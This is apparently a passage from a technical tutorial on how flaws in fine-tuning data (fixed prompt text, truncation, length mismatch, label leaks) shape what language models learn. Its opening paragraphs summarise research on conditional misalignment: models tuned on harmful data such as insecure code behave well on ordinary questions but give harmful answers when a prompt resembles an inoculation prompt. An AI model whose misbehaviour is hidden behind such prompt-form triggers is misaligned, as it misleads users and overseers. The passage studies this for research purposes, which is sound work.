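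A different explanation is that the model learns to show the behaviour only when the training text is present. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that irrelevant fixed text can have this effect too. It partly suppressed learned behaviour in most of their experiments, though not in their version of the Spanish one. In another experiment, they wanted a model to learn to answer in French but not playfully. Training with a fixed request for playfulness suppressed both habits. Using thousands of rewordings of the request instead restored most of the French and slightly increased playfulness. Riché and Warncke still think that inoculation, when it works well, mainly affects the behaviour it names. They ran each condition only once, so small differences are weak evidence.

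These experiments show that text that never changes can affect what a model learns, even though it cannot help the model predict which response is right. The text can make part of the response unsurprising, and the model can come to depend on it. A developer who removes the text afterwards may lose wanted behaviour, and unwanted behaviour may return if similar text appears.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that behaviour returned in this way in models tuned with inoculation prompts on harmful data, such as insecure code. The models behaved well on ordinary questions but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the inoculation prompt in form, even if it meant the opposite. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that more of the behaviour returns when the new prompt produces internal activity closer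 to that produced by the original prompt. Dubiński and colleagues also found this dependence on the prompt without inoculation. GPT-4o trained on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary chat gave harmful answers to less than 0.4% of general questions, but to 25.0% when a prompt asked for the answer as a Python string.

The remedy is to include examples without the fixed text. In *Don't Inoculate Everything*, Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues (2026) gave varied ordinary prompts to the 5% of their examples that showed only the wanted behaviour, and kept the inoculation prompt on the rest. They repeated these clean examples until they made up 25% of training. Across six experiments, this reduced the unwanted behaviour under ordinary prompts and preserved more of the wanted behaviour than inoculating everything. A control that used the same examples and repetitions but put the inoculation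 prompt on all of them did less well, so the contrast between prompts accounts for part of the gain. The method depends on choosing the clean examples carefully. The unwanted behaviour returned much more often when the researchers included examples of it among those with ordinary prompts, whereas mistakenly putting the inoculation prompt on clean examples did little harm.

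## Experiments with mismatched lengths

A tuned model can also learn to depend on the length of its training examples. This could affect the broadband company in three ways. Live tickets may be longer than the training tickets, or a length limit may cut them off. Some requests may call for a longer response than any in the training set. Some tickets may need more reasoning steps than the training tickets did, such as a thread with five complaints, three of them already resolved.

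A network can fail on longer examples for reasons other than pattern-matching. Because it uses the position of each token, it may handle unfamiliar positions badly even if it has learned the right rule. The longer task may also exceed its capacity. To separate these explanations, an experiment has to change one kind of length and hold the others fixed, for example by adding steps to a problem without adding tokens to the prompt.

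### Evidence beyond the cutoff

Training programs usually discard tokens beyond a maximum length. Suppose the company's limit is 512 tokens and one email thread has 700. In the first 450 tokens, a customer disputes a bill and gets a refund. In the last 100 tokens, the same customer reports a dropped connection. The program discards tokens 513 to 700, so the model trains on the billing dispute with the label Network.

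The label is correct for the full thread, but nothing in the remaining text supports it. The model can lower its loss on this example only by memorising it or by finding something in the first 512 tokens that happens to predict Network. Suppose that 60% of the truncated tickets that open with a billing dispute belong to Billing and 40% to Network. The lowest average loss the model can reach from the visible complaint is then

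$$-0.6 \ln 0.6 - 0.4 \ln 0.4 \approx 0.67 \text{ nats}$$

The loss could be close to zero with the whole thread. When the thread is truncated, the model can reduce the loss further only by using a cue, such as a forwarding header that is more common on Network tickets.

If the live system also cuts tickets at 512 tokens, training and use match, and an ordinary test set will show the low accuracy but not its cause. If the live system reads all 700 tokens, the model receives the deciding evidence but was not trained to use evidence that late in a prompt. The company could check for this by moving the unresolved complaint to the start of the thread while keeping the total length the same. If the answer becomes correct, the model can recognise the fault but misses it when it appears late in the thread.

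Truncation is common in research on language models and computer security. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., NDSS Symposium 2026) reviewed 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 and judged that 24 had a problem with inputs too long for the model. The problem was present throughout 14 papers, in part of another four, and likely in six more. Only ten of the 24 discussed it.

They then measured how many functions with known security flaws exceed common limits in three datasets:

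| Dataset | Vulnerable functions | Over 512 tokens | Over 1,024 tokens | Over 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devign | 12,460 | 41.7% | 21.2% | 7.9% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 51.8% | 30.8% | 14.5% |
| PrimeVul | 6,004 | 64.9% | 43.2% | 22.6% |

Eight of the 15 reviewed papers on vulnerability detection used at least one model with a limit of 512 tokens or fewer, which would truncate about half of these functions. In the vulnerability CVE-2014-2669, the line that causes the error comes after the first 512 tokens.

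These figures measure how often text is lost and do not directly measure accuracy. A 600-token function may well have its faulty line in the part that remains, and Evertz and colleagues did not retrain a detector with a longer limit to measure the gain. A small gain would not be reassuring. They cite earlier work in which detectors scored highly but could not tell vulnerable functions from patched versions of the same functions. Such a detector would lose little from truncation because it was not using the faulty line.

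### Cutting off the answer

When training examples include long chains of thought, a length limit often removes the end of the response, where the answer is. *s1* (2025) compared two models trained on the same kind of reasoning data, one with a limit of 4,096 tokens, which truncated 74% of the examples, and one with a limit of 32,768, which truncated none. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of reasoning tokens at test time in brackets.

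| Test | Trained with a 4,096-token limit | Trained with a 32,768-token limit |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 30.0% (20,721) | 50.0% (6,984) |
| MATH-500 | 90.0% (5,324) | 91.0% (3,268) |
| GPQA | 52.5% (6,841) | 53.0% (3,568) |

The model trained on shorter sequences wrote longer reasoning chains. *s1* attributes this to the model rarely seeing an answer follow the reasoning in training, which gave it little practice in stopping to answer. The 20-point accuracy gap on AIME 2024 is only six problems, since the test has 30, and accuracy on the other two tests barely differed. The change in length is better evidence than the accuracy gap because it appeared on all three tests.

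With complete examples, by contrast, a model in *Z1* (2025) trained on the longest available chains reasoned for longer at test time than one trained on a random selection. Lee and colleagues found that their short leaked chains led to longer outputs, but that the shortness itself did not cause the harm. The average length of the training data therefore does not reliably predict how a model will behave unless one also knows what the short examples leave out.

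A lower limit also does no harm if it removes little. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) compared training limits of 16,384 and 32,768 tokens and found similar accuracy and output lengths, probably because few examples reached the lower limit.

### Responses longer than any in training

In 2024, language models could read prompts of 100,000 tokens but rarely wrote more than 2,000 words, even when a user asked for 10,000. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (*LongWriter*, 2024) found this limit in all eight models they tested and suspected that the tuning data caused it. They removed every response above a certain length from a set of 180,000 chat examples and tuned the base model GLM-4-9B on the rest.

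| Longest response in training | Share of the data kept | Longest output at test time |
|---|---|---|
| 500 words | 72% | about 600 words |
| 1,000 words | 98% | about 900 words |
| 2,000 words | 99.9% | about 1,800 words |

The first model was also trained on less data, which could account for some of its deficit. But the training sets of the second and third models differ by only 1.9% of the examples, and the third model generated twice as much text.

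Unfamiliar positions are an unlikely explanation, because the base model had trained on much longer texts before tuning. To test whether the models lacked the capacity for long outputs, Bai and colleagues added 6,000 responses of 2,000 to 32,000 words to the tuning data. Models tuned on the combined set wrote more than 10,000 words without a loss of quality. The earlier models had apparently learned when responses usually end and stopped there even when the prompt specified a greater length. This is pattern-matching in the behavioural sense, because the output length did not change with the requested length.

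The long examples came from GPT-4o, which had the same limit. To avoid it, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4o write a plan with a word count for each paragraph, then write the paragraphs one at a time, with the earlier text included in the prompt. For requests of 4,000 words or more, GPT-4o's score for matching the requested length rose from 5.6 to 86.8 out of 100, and its quality score rose slightly. GPT-4o could therefore produce the content, but not in a single response.

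Even after researchers found the cause of the limit, most of the models tested in *WritingBench* (2025) still stopped at around 3,000 tokens. Bai and colleagues' model was one of two exceptions.

### What the prompt asks for and what the response gives

The effect of short training responses also depends on what their prompts request. Experiments on this, under the name "window shifting", tuned GPT-4.1 on 500 requests with responses of a chosen length. Each training prompt began with a phrase about length, such as "Respond briefly" or a request for the most detailed answer possible. The researchers then measured the length of the model's responses under a range of such phrases. Averaged over those phrases, the change was roughly

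$$\frac{\ell_{\text{after}}}{\ell_{\text{before}}} \approx \sqrt{\frac{\ell_{\text{data}}}{\ell_{\text{phrase}}}}$$

The left side is the ratio of response length after tuning to response length before tuning. On the right, ℓ_data is the average length of the training responses, and ℓ_phrase is the length the untuned model writes when given the training phrase. If the training responses are a quarter of the length their phrase normally produces, responses after tuning are about half as long as before. The relationship was similar in four other models. The change was largest when the test phrase matched the training phrase and smaller when it was a request for something very different.

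So a model can learn to write less from responses that are shorter than their prompts ask for, even if those responses aren't short in absolute terms. It can also learn to write more from fairly short responses if their prompts ask for even shorter ones.

Training on mismatched lengths made the model less sensitive to length instructions that it should have followed. The researchers measured how much response length varied between phrases, as the standard deviation divided by the mean. This was 0.81 for the untuned model and 0.89 for a model trained on fairly short responses with no added phrase. It was only 0.29 for a model trained on the same kind of responses with requests for very detailed answers. That model had largely stopped adjusting its length to the request. The training responses had the same lengths in both cases, so unfamiliar positions and a lack of capacity cannot explain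 the difference.

The method also failed at its original purpose, which was to produce a stronger effect than ordinary tuning. When asked for short responses, the model trained with a contrary phrase wrote 19.0% less than the untuned model, and the one trained without a phrase wrote 20.1% less. (A later section describes a released model, Tülu 3, in which formatting triggers short answers.)

### Running out of room and stopping early

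A response can be incomplete because it reached the token limit or because the model ended it early. *Reasoning-Trace Collapse* (2026) separated the two cases in Olmo-3-7B, a reasoning model, after further fine-tuning. On chemistry questions, 41.8% of responses ended before the reasoning was complete, and nearly all of these reached the limit of 32,768 tokens. On school mathematics, 55.1% were incomplete, but only 0.4% of responses reached the limit. In the other incomplete responses, the model produced the end-of-response token in the middle of its reasoning.

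Raising the limit might fix some of the chemistry answers but would not improve the mathematics ones. Scoring both as wrong hides this difference. The figures come from one training run, and the cause of the early stopping is unknown.

Longer training chains are not always better, even when every response finishes. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), models trained on chains from DeepSeek-R1 reached a lower training loss than models trained on shorter chains from gpt-oss-120b, but generalized worse. Tripling the number of training steps did not close the gap.

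### Problems that need more steps

Problems with more steps usually have longer prompts and solutions too. This is a difficulty in Lin and colleagues' Sokoban experiments, where a larger grid means more text, more moves and harder planning.

In *Exploring Length Generalization in Large Language Models*, Anil, Wu and colleagues (2022) tuned LaMDA models of 244 million to 64 billion parameters on parity, a simple task in which the model must tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones. The training strings were 10 to 21 digits long. The models did well at those lengths and badly on longer strings, and the largest was little better than the smallest.

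Anil and colleagues then kept every string at 30 digits and varied only the number of ones. A model trained on strings with 10 to 20 ones was always right within that range but no better than chance outside it. Position cannot explain the failure, because the model had seen every position in training. Limited capacity is also an unlikely explanation, because a string with three ones is no harder than one with fifteen. They inferred that the model counted the ones and learned which answer went with each count, so it had no answer for a count it had not seen.

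Models tuned on steps that wrote out the running result after each digit still failed on longer strings. Anil and colleagues added padding so that the digit needed for each step was always the same distance away, which helped but left a large gap. Unfamiliar positions were therefore only part of the cause.

Another possible cause is the build-up of small errors. If a model gets each step wrong with probability e, independently of the others, the chance that it gets all k steps right is

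$$(1-e)^k$$

If a model makes an error on 2% of steps, it has a 92% chance of getting all four steps right in a four-step problem and a 67% chance of getting all twenty right in a twenty-step problem. A model that has learned the right procedure can therefore still lose accuracy as the number of steps grows. But when the string was longer than those in training, the tuned models made mistakes even in the first few steps, so the accumulation of errors does not fully explain their loss of accuracy.

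An untuned LaMDA model with 128 billion parameters did much better. Anil and colleagues rephrased the task as a series of coin flips and put a few short worked examples in the prompt. The model could then often follow the same steps correctly for up to 20 flips. This is evidence against a general lack of capacity in such models, although the model was larger and the wording easier than in the tuning experiments. On a second task, tracking the values of variables in a short program, worked examples did not give tuned models the same benefit.

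Later work confirms that positions matter. *The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in Transformers* (2025) used a special position encoding that let a model solve longer parity problems by writing out the steps. The model did much worse on longer problems with either of two more common encodings.

### Training on a single length

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, built a task from strings of letters and two operations. One operation shifts each letter 13 places along the alphabet, and the other moves the first letter to the end of the string. The model writes the string after each operation and then gives the final answer. A model trained only on four-letter strings scored 100% on new four-letter strings and 0% on strings of two, three, five and six letters. Given a five-letter string, it might answer with four letters.

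They ran a similar test on the number of operations. One model had trained only on problems that apply the alphabet shift twice, which restores the original string. When asked to apply it once to AABD, the model wrote some extra letters, then the correct result, NNOQ, but then continued and answered AABD. It could do the one step required, so lack of capacity does not explain this error.

Most of these models were small, with between 62,000 and 3 billion parameters, and were trained from scratch only on this task, so the results may not apply to larger, pretrained models. Zhao and colleagues partly addressed this limitation by tuning two pretrained models, LLaMA3-8B and Qwen3-14B, on problems with two operations. Both scored 100% on two operations and 0% on one. On three operations, LLaMA scored 0% and Qwen 0.26%.

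The more serious objection is that if every training problem has two operations, the rules "apply the operations listed" and "always apply two operations" fit the data equally well. Similarly, if the request never changes, a model can fit the data while ignoring the request. The pretrained models also trained for 24,000 steps of 128 examples each, which was plenty of time for the habit of applying two operations to form. The experiment is good evidence that uniform data can produce a rigid habit, even in a capable model. But it does not support Zhao and colleagues' broader conclusion that chain-of-thought reasoning is "largely a brittle mirage", because most models train on problems of many lengths.

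Their results suggest that variety helps. Padding every four-letter example to the same total length did not improve scores on other lengths, but packing several examples together and cutting them into segments did. The segments vary in effective length and also place letters and operations at new positions, so this comparison does not show whether the improvement came from the varied lengths or the new positions. A better control would keep the four-letter strings but start them at random positions.

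Zhao and colleagues also offer a theoretical bound on the loss at test time:

$$R_{\text{test}} \le \hat{R}_{\text{train}} + 2B\Delta + B\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

B is the largest possible loss on one example, n is the number of training examples, and Δ measures how much the training and test distributions differ, from 0 to 1. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ. If the training set contains only four-letter strings and the test set only five-letter ones, the two never overlap and Δ is 1. The bound is then at least 2B, but the loss can never exceed B, so the bound is consistent with any result from complete success to complete failure. The evidence for failure comes from the experiments.

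### When written reasoning hurts

More recent experiments give models a range of lengths in training. In *Boule or Baguette?*, Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026) fine-tuned pretrained Qwen, Gemma and Llama models to decide whether statements in formal logic are true. Some models wrote a proof first and others answered directly. They trained all the models on statements with proofs up to the median length and tested them on statements with longer proofs.

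Models that wrote proofs, especially the larger ones, usually did better on two sets with a wide variety of statements. Direct answers did better on two sets with little variety, including one with very long proofs. The gap reached 50 points for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on the pigeonhole problem, which asks whether a given number of pigeons can fit into a given number of holes without sharing.

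Much of this loss came from proofs that never ended. The models that wrote proofs generally gave fewer wrong answers, but on the long problems they often failed to reach an answer. This suggests that they had trouble with long outputs more than a bad rule for judging statements. The direct models' success is also ambiguous, since a narrow set of problems may have a cue that still works at greater lengths. Testing these models on pairs of pigeonhole statements that look alike but have opposite answers would help show whether they use such a cue.

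Tong and colleagues also studied a one-layer network on a simpler task, in which symbols form separate chains and the network must tell whether one symbol leads to another. They compared how the longest chain it could learn, D, grew with the width of the network, H:

$$D_{\text{direct}} \propto H \qquad D_{\text{reasoning}} \propto \sqrt{H}$$

To handle chains twice as long, the network needs twice the width if it answers directly and four times the width if it first lists the symbols in the chain. A longer list makes the relevant symbol harder to pick out. This limit comes from the network's capacity and has nothing to do with surface cues. But when there were many chains, written reasoning stayed accurate on longer distances, while the accuracy of direct answers fell roughly with the square of the number of chains. Tong and colleagues caution that the language models may fail for other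 reasons.

*StepJEPA* (2026) includes a test designed to avoid several of these confounds. Each problem gives a row of 16 to 24 zeros and ones and a rule for updating it. Models train on one to four updates and are tested on six or eight. The row does not get longer with more updates, and the prompt shows the number of updates as repeated marks, so the test introduces no new number symbols. A failure is therefore more likely to come from the extra steps than from a longer row or an unfamiliar symbol.

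Developers can also avoid the mismatch by splitting long reasoning into pieces about as long as those in training. In *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a model solves Sudoku puzzles in segments of this kind and carries a summary from one to the next, while the total amount of reasoning can be orders of magnitude greater. The paper describes this as much easier than true length generalization, because the model never has to handle a context much longer than those it was trained on. The same approach let GPT-4o write long articles one paragraph at a time. It works only if the summary or earlier text keeps the information that the next piece needs.

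## Tests that find leaks in a dataset before training

The experiments described so far reveal flaws by training language models on flawed data. Checking a new dataset this way takes a lot of compute. Several other tests take less because they use only the data and a small classifier.

### Hiding part of the prompt

The procedure for a partial-input test, which Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) set out in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, is essentially this:

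1. Choose a part of the prompt to keep, such as the ticket number.
2. Delete the rest of the prompt from every training and test example.
3. Train a new classifier to predict the label from what remains.
4. Compare its accuracy on the test examples with the majority-class rate, which is the accuracy of always giving the most common label.

If the classifier is clearly more accurate than always guessing the most common label, the part of the prompt it was shown contains information about the label, which means I(Y; C) in the earlier loss formula is above zero for that part.

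*Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) reported an early and influential use of the test. Each example in the data pairs a premise with a hypothesis, and the task is to decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis definitely true, possibly true or definitely false. Crowd workers were shown a premise and wrote one hypothesis for each label. A simple word-based classifier given only the hypotheses labelled 67.0% of the SNLI test set correctly, while always guessing the most common label would have scored 34.3%. On MultiNLI, a second dataset, the classifier scored 52% to 54%, compared with about 35% for guessing the most common label.

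The cues came from the workers' habits. They often added a word such as "nobody" or "no" to write a false hypothesis. To write a true one, they replaced specific words with general ones such as "animal" and "outdoors". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their example of a true hypothesis was "There are animals outdoors." When a hypothesis only had to be possible, workers often added a purpose or a cause, which made the sentence longer. They knew the label before they wrote the text, as does someone who writes a chain of thought with the answer in view.

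Text written by language models contains such cues too. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) ran the same test on model-written training sets, and the hypothesis alone again predicted the label well. Classifiers trained on one model's sentences did much better on other models' sentences than on SNLI, so different models may produce similar cues.

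### Predicting the truth from style

*Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) applied a very simple version of the test to TruthfulQA, which measures whether models repeat common falsehoods. In its binary-choice form, each of 790 questions has one true and one false answer. The paper used a logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, with six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, its word count, its average word length, and how varied its words are. Without the questions, the classifier labeled 68.9% of the answers correctly, compared with 50% by chance.

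Most of the signal comes from negation. Without the two negation features, accuracy falls to 58.2%. The word "no" appears in 195 true answers and 49 false ones, and "nothing" appears in 61 true answers and 0 false ones. Some of this imbalance is unavoidable, because many questions are about misconceptions and the truth is often that nothing happens. But a model could use the pattern to identify true answers without using any information about the subject.

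Namjoo and colleagues ran the same six features on 13 other benchmarks. The table also gives the AUC, the chance that the classifier scores a random example with one label above a random example with the other. An AUC of 0.5 means no signal.

| Benchmark | Task | Accuracy (%) | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval QA | Spotting invented answers | 94.4 | 0.973 |
| MedHallu | Spotting invented medical answers | 74.2 | 0.821 |
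| TruthfulQA | Telling truth from common falsehoods | 68.9 | 0.715 |
| MultiNLI | Inference between sentences | 62.2 | 0.641 |
| SNLI | Inference between sentences | 55.8 | 0.591 |
| MultiRC | Reading comprehension | 60.5 | 0.588 |
| SelfCheckGPT | Spotting invented statements | 72.7 | 0.580 |
| FEVER | Fact checking | 54.8 | 0.578 |
| ANLI | Inference between sentences | 53.0 | 0.559 |
| VitaminC | Fact checking | 58.3 | 0.550 |
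| OpenBookQA | Multiple-choice science | 75.0 | 0.542 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions | 61.8 | 0.525 |
| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 50.2 | 0.509 |
| RTE | Inference between sentences | 48.7 | 0.500 |

A classifier's accuracy should be compared with the score from always guessing the most common label. In OpenBookQA, three of every four options are wrong, so a classifier that labels every option wrong scores 75%. RTE has no detectable signal, but with only 277 examples its 95% interval runs from 0.435 to 0.571, so it could still contain a modest cue.

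The worst case, HaluEval QA, leaks its labels mostly through answer length. Its invented answers average 11.2 words and its correct ones 2.3, and without the length features the AUC drops to 0.544. Another benchmark, HaluBench, has the same flaw because it copied 10,000 of these examples with their labels.

The result of such a test depends on the classifier. On SNLI, a classifier that uses the six features finds little, although the words of the hypothesis reveal a lot about the label. A stronger classifier finds more cues but may also use knowledge from outside the dataset. Namjoo and colleagues cite earlier work in which a tuned language model saw only the answer options of TruthfulQA and scored 83%. The model may have drawn on general knowledge, such as the fact that watermelon seeds don't grow in the stomach, which is not a leak. It helps to test for leaks with a classifier that is too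 simple to do the task.

### From test sets to training sets

These audits examined benchmarks, where a cue inflates scores. In training data, a cue can also change what the model learns. The procedure applies directly if the response contains something checkable that can serve as the label, such as a team's name or a final number. It is even easier to apply to preference data, because auditors can use the same six features to test whether style alone predicts which answer people preferred.

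Namjoo and colleagues also tested whether the cues in TruthfulQA affect what a classifier learns. They trained nine classifiers to recognise true answers, each using the internal representations of a different language model. They trained one version of each classifier on all 790 pairs and another on a cleaned set of 476, then tested both on 131 new pairs in which the false answers had the style of true ones. Cleaning the data raised accuracy significantly for five of the nine. With representations from Llama 3.2 3B, for example, accuracy rose from 26.7% to 45.0%. Training on random subsets of 476 pairs gave 24.2%, so the smaller training set does not explain the gain. Accuracy was still below chance even after cleaning, so this classifier still relied partly on cues. On 131 pairs written without regard to style, cleaning made no significant difference. The experiment did not change the language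 models themselves, so it is only indirect evidence about instruction tuning.

Cleaning a dataset by deleting the examples that a classifier gets right can create new cues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a developer deletes every contradiction containing "no", the word then appears mostly under the other two labels. Namjoo and colleagues' method removes one pair at a time, refits the classifier after each removal, and then restores any pair that does no harm. This reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2%, while removing pairs in an order fixed at the start could not bring the AUC below 0.583. However, the method removed topics unevenly, keeping only one of the ten questions about politics but all nine in the "subjective" category. A developer who cleans training data this way should check which subjects remain.

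### Leaks in written reasoning

A partial-input test on reasoning is harder to interpret, because good reasoning ends with the answer and so reveals it. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, tried to separate the useful content of an explanation from the answer it gives away. They trained a model, the simulator, to predict an answer ŷ from the input x, from the explanation e, or from both. They then split the examples into a leaking group (k = 1), where the simulator predicts the answer from the explanation alone, and a non-leaking group (k = 0), where it doesn't. The score (LAS) averages the explanation's benefit over the two groups:

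$$\text{LAS}_k = \frac{1}{n_k}\sum_{i:\,k_i = k}\Big(\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i, e_i] - \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_i \mid x_i]\Big), \qquad \text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}(\text{LAS}_0 + \text{LAS}_1)$$

Each bold 1 equals one if the simulator is right given the information after the bar, and zero otherwise. The number of examples in group k is n_k.

Suppose the broadband company has 100 tickets with written reasoning:

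| Group | Tickets | Right from ticket alone | Right from ticket and reasoning | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaking | 80 | 56 | 80 | 0.30 |
| Non-leaking | 20 | 12 | 13 | 0.05 |

Over all 100 tickets, the reasoning raises the simulator's accuracy by 25 points. The adjusted score is (0.30 + 0.05) / 2, or 17.5 points.

Averaging limits the leaking group to half of the score but doesn't remove the leak's effect within that group. If the reasoning for the 80 leaking tickets consisted only of "Network should handle it", with the correct team named in each case, the simulator would still get all 80 right and the gain would still be 0.30.

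Heavy leakage also makes LAS unstable. Hase and colleagues estimated that human explanations leak the answer about 85% of the time in a dataset that tests everyday knowledge and 97% of the time in one that tests inference between sentences. At 97%, only three examples in a sample of 100 don't leak, and those three determine half the score. Changing the simulator's prediction on one of them would move LAS by about 17 points.

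Sia, Belyy and colleagues (2022), in *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI*, also warn that LAS's averaging may not correct for leakage when leakage is frequent. They generated some explanations from the label alone, which therefore could not explain anything about the example. These scored slightly higher on LAS (0.068) than explanations generated from the full example and the label (0.047). One reason may be that an explanation's form often reveals the label, since "A is a B" usually goes with a true hypothesis and "A is not a B" with a false one.

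LAS is therefore a poor criterion for accepting a training set. Reporting the two groups' gains and sizes separately is more informative. Asking people to rate the reasoning is unlikely to expose a leak either. When Hase and colleagues collected ratings from crowd workers, the best predictor of a high rating was that the explanation alone revealed the answer.

### Finding where the answer first appears

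Computing the answer-first rate from the distillation experiments requires finding where a chain of thought first states the answer. Two 2026 studies built detectors for this to examine how one model's reasoning helps another, but they could also be used to screen training data.

Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning that Travels*, cut each chain of thought into ten segments. For AIME problems, whose answers are whole numbers, a program searches for the correct number standing on its own. This can produce false matches, for example when an intermediate result equals the answer. For multiple-choice questions and logic puzzles, where the answer can take many forms, a language model must find the first segment that states the complete answer in one continuous statement, without solving the problem itself. Cheng and colleagues checked 50 of the model's decisions on each of these two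 tasks and agreed with all of them. This is good evidence that the model is reliable, though its true error rate on each task could still be as high as about 6%.

An answer can also leak piece by piece. The solution to one of the logic puzzles is a grid of facts, such as who lives in which house. When other models had to answer from a partial chain, they first succeeded after an average of 82.8% of these facts had appeared, often before the complete solution did. Cheng and colleagues therefore had the judge record each part of a multi-part answer as it appeared.

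Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, detected stated answers in mathematics with text patterns, such as "the answer is" followed by the correct value. For multiple-choice questions, a judge model read each sentence with its preceding context and decided whether it concluded that a particular option was right, not merely considered it. They compared the detectors with labels they had assigned by hand to between 37 and 100 sentences per dataset. Precision is the share of detections that were correct, and recall is the share of actual answer statements that the detector found.

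| Questions | Detector | Precision | Recall | Median position of first statement | Stated in first half |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | Text patterns | 0.92 | 0.74 | 87% of the way through | 15.6% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | Judge model | 0.67 | 0.86 | 88% | 12.6% |
| LSAT (law school admission) | Judge model | 0.68 | 0.71 | 89% | 10.2% |

The F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 0.82, 0.75 and 0.70. These are well below the perfect agreement in the other study, but Cheng and colleagues checked the judge's choice of segment, while Roytburg and colleagues checked decisions about single sentences, which leave less room for error.

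The last two columns describe correct chains from ordinary reasoning models, so some early answers are normal. Lee and colleagues, using different models and problems, found a higher rate in their blind chains. A developer should therefore run the same detector on a comparison set written without the answer and compare the two rates.

### Measuring repetition

Template overfitting requires other measurements. The simplest is to count prompt skeletons. A skeleton is what remains of a prompt after a program replaces the inserted details with blanks. The broadband company's 10,000 prompts all have the same skeleton.

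A raw count can mislead if one skeleton dominates. If p_k is the share of prompts with skeleton k, the effective number of skeletons is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_k p_k^2}$$

Fifty equally common skeletons give a result of 50. If one of them accounts for 90% of the prompts and the other 49 share the rest equally, the result is about 1.2.

Skeletons that differ by one synonym still count as distinct, so it also helps to search for near-duplicates. One method lists every five-word run in two requests and divides the number of runs they share by the number that occur in either. Another compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Roytburg and colleagues used embeddings to find repetition within a chain of thought, and flagged a step if its similarity to any earlier step exceeded 0.85. The same calculation works on requests, but someone would need to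 recheck the threshold by hand. Embeddings can also place "which team should handle this" very close to "which team should not", although the right answers differ.

To check whether the request affects the answer, which none of these counts measures, the developer can run a partial-input test that hides only the request and see whether accuracy falls.

### Auditing the support tickets

Suppose the company sets aside 2,000 of its 10,000 closed tickets, trains small classifiers on the others, and gets these results:

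| What the classifier sees | Accuracy on the 2,000 tickets |
|---|---|
| Nothing (always answers Network) | 45% |
| "Closed by" field | 100% |
| Ticket number | 72% |
| Product | 58% |
| Ticket text and product | 84% |
| Ticket text, product and request | 84% |

Three fields each predict the label more accurately than guessing the majority class, but not all of them are leaks. The company has to check whether each field will have a value, and mean the same thing, when a new ticket arrives. "Closed by" will be empty, so the company must remove it. It also needs to find out whether staff renumber tickets after assigning them to a team. If they do, it must remove the ticket number too. Customers choose the product before anyone routes the ticket, so the model may use that field.

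The company should then check which words in the ticket text carry the most weight. If "regards, Network Operations" is among them, someone has pasted staff replies into the tickets. The company should rerun the test after each deletion, because removing an obvious leak can make a smaller one easier to see. Shuffling the labels and retraining shows how far accuracy can drift from the majority-class rate by chance.

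The last two rows are equal because the request never changes. If the company adds requests for the team that should *not* handle a ticket, a classifier that sees the request should be more accurate than one that doesn't. This comparison needs a classifier that can combine the request with the ticket, which a plain logistic regression on separate words cannot do.

Exact matching would work badly on the chains of thought because "network" is an ordinary word in a complaint about broadband. A judge model could instead find the first sentence in each chain that assigns the ticket to a team. The company could then compare how early that sentence appears with how early it appears in reasoning by someone who had not seen the label. The company can check for length mismatch without a classifier by comparing word counts from the training prompts and the live queue.

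### Cues that pass the test

A low score on a partial-input test rules out only the cues that this classifier can find in this part of the prompt. Feng and colleagues show how much can remain. They added one code word to each premise in SNLI and another to each hypothesis, chosen so that the pair determines the label:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | true | possible | false |
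| **C in premise** | false | true | possible |
| **E in premise** | possible | false | true |

Each code word can appear with any of the three labels, so the cue is useless if either sentence is hidden. A model given both sentences can predict the label from the pair of code words, without using the sentences' meaning.

There is also a natural case in SNLI. A classifier that saw only the hypotheses scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised the score to 74.6%, solving 15% of the examples the first classifier had failed. Given the noun "camera" and the hypothesis "The young boy is crying", it correctly answered "false". A person could not deduce this from those words, but in the training data, children near cameras tend to be smiling.

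Ticket data could contain such combinations too. For example, the first digit of the ticket number might identify the team only when combined with the month. Testing pairs of fields would find that cue, but the number of combinations grows too quickly to test them all.

### Cues that the model does not use

A high score does not prove that a model trained on the full prompts uses the cue. Gururangan and colleagues took the test examples that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong and gave them to three models that saw both sentences. The best model scored 72.7% on these examples and 93.4% on the rest. They concluded that such models rely heavily on the cues, and the drop is consistent with that. But a model that followed only the classifier's cues would have scored zero on the examples the classifier got wrong, so the best model must have used the premise much of the time. Those examples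 may also be harder for other reasons.

Editing the input gives more direct evidence. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) discusses Srikanth and Rudinger's proposal to use edited examples to check whether models that see the full input rely on such cues. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) studies models that judge where an AI agent went wrong. It moves a cue within the record of the agent's actions but leaves the error in place, so any change in the model's answer is caused by the cue.

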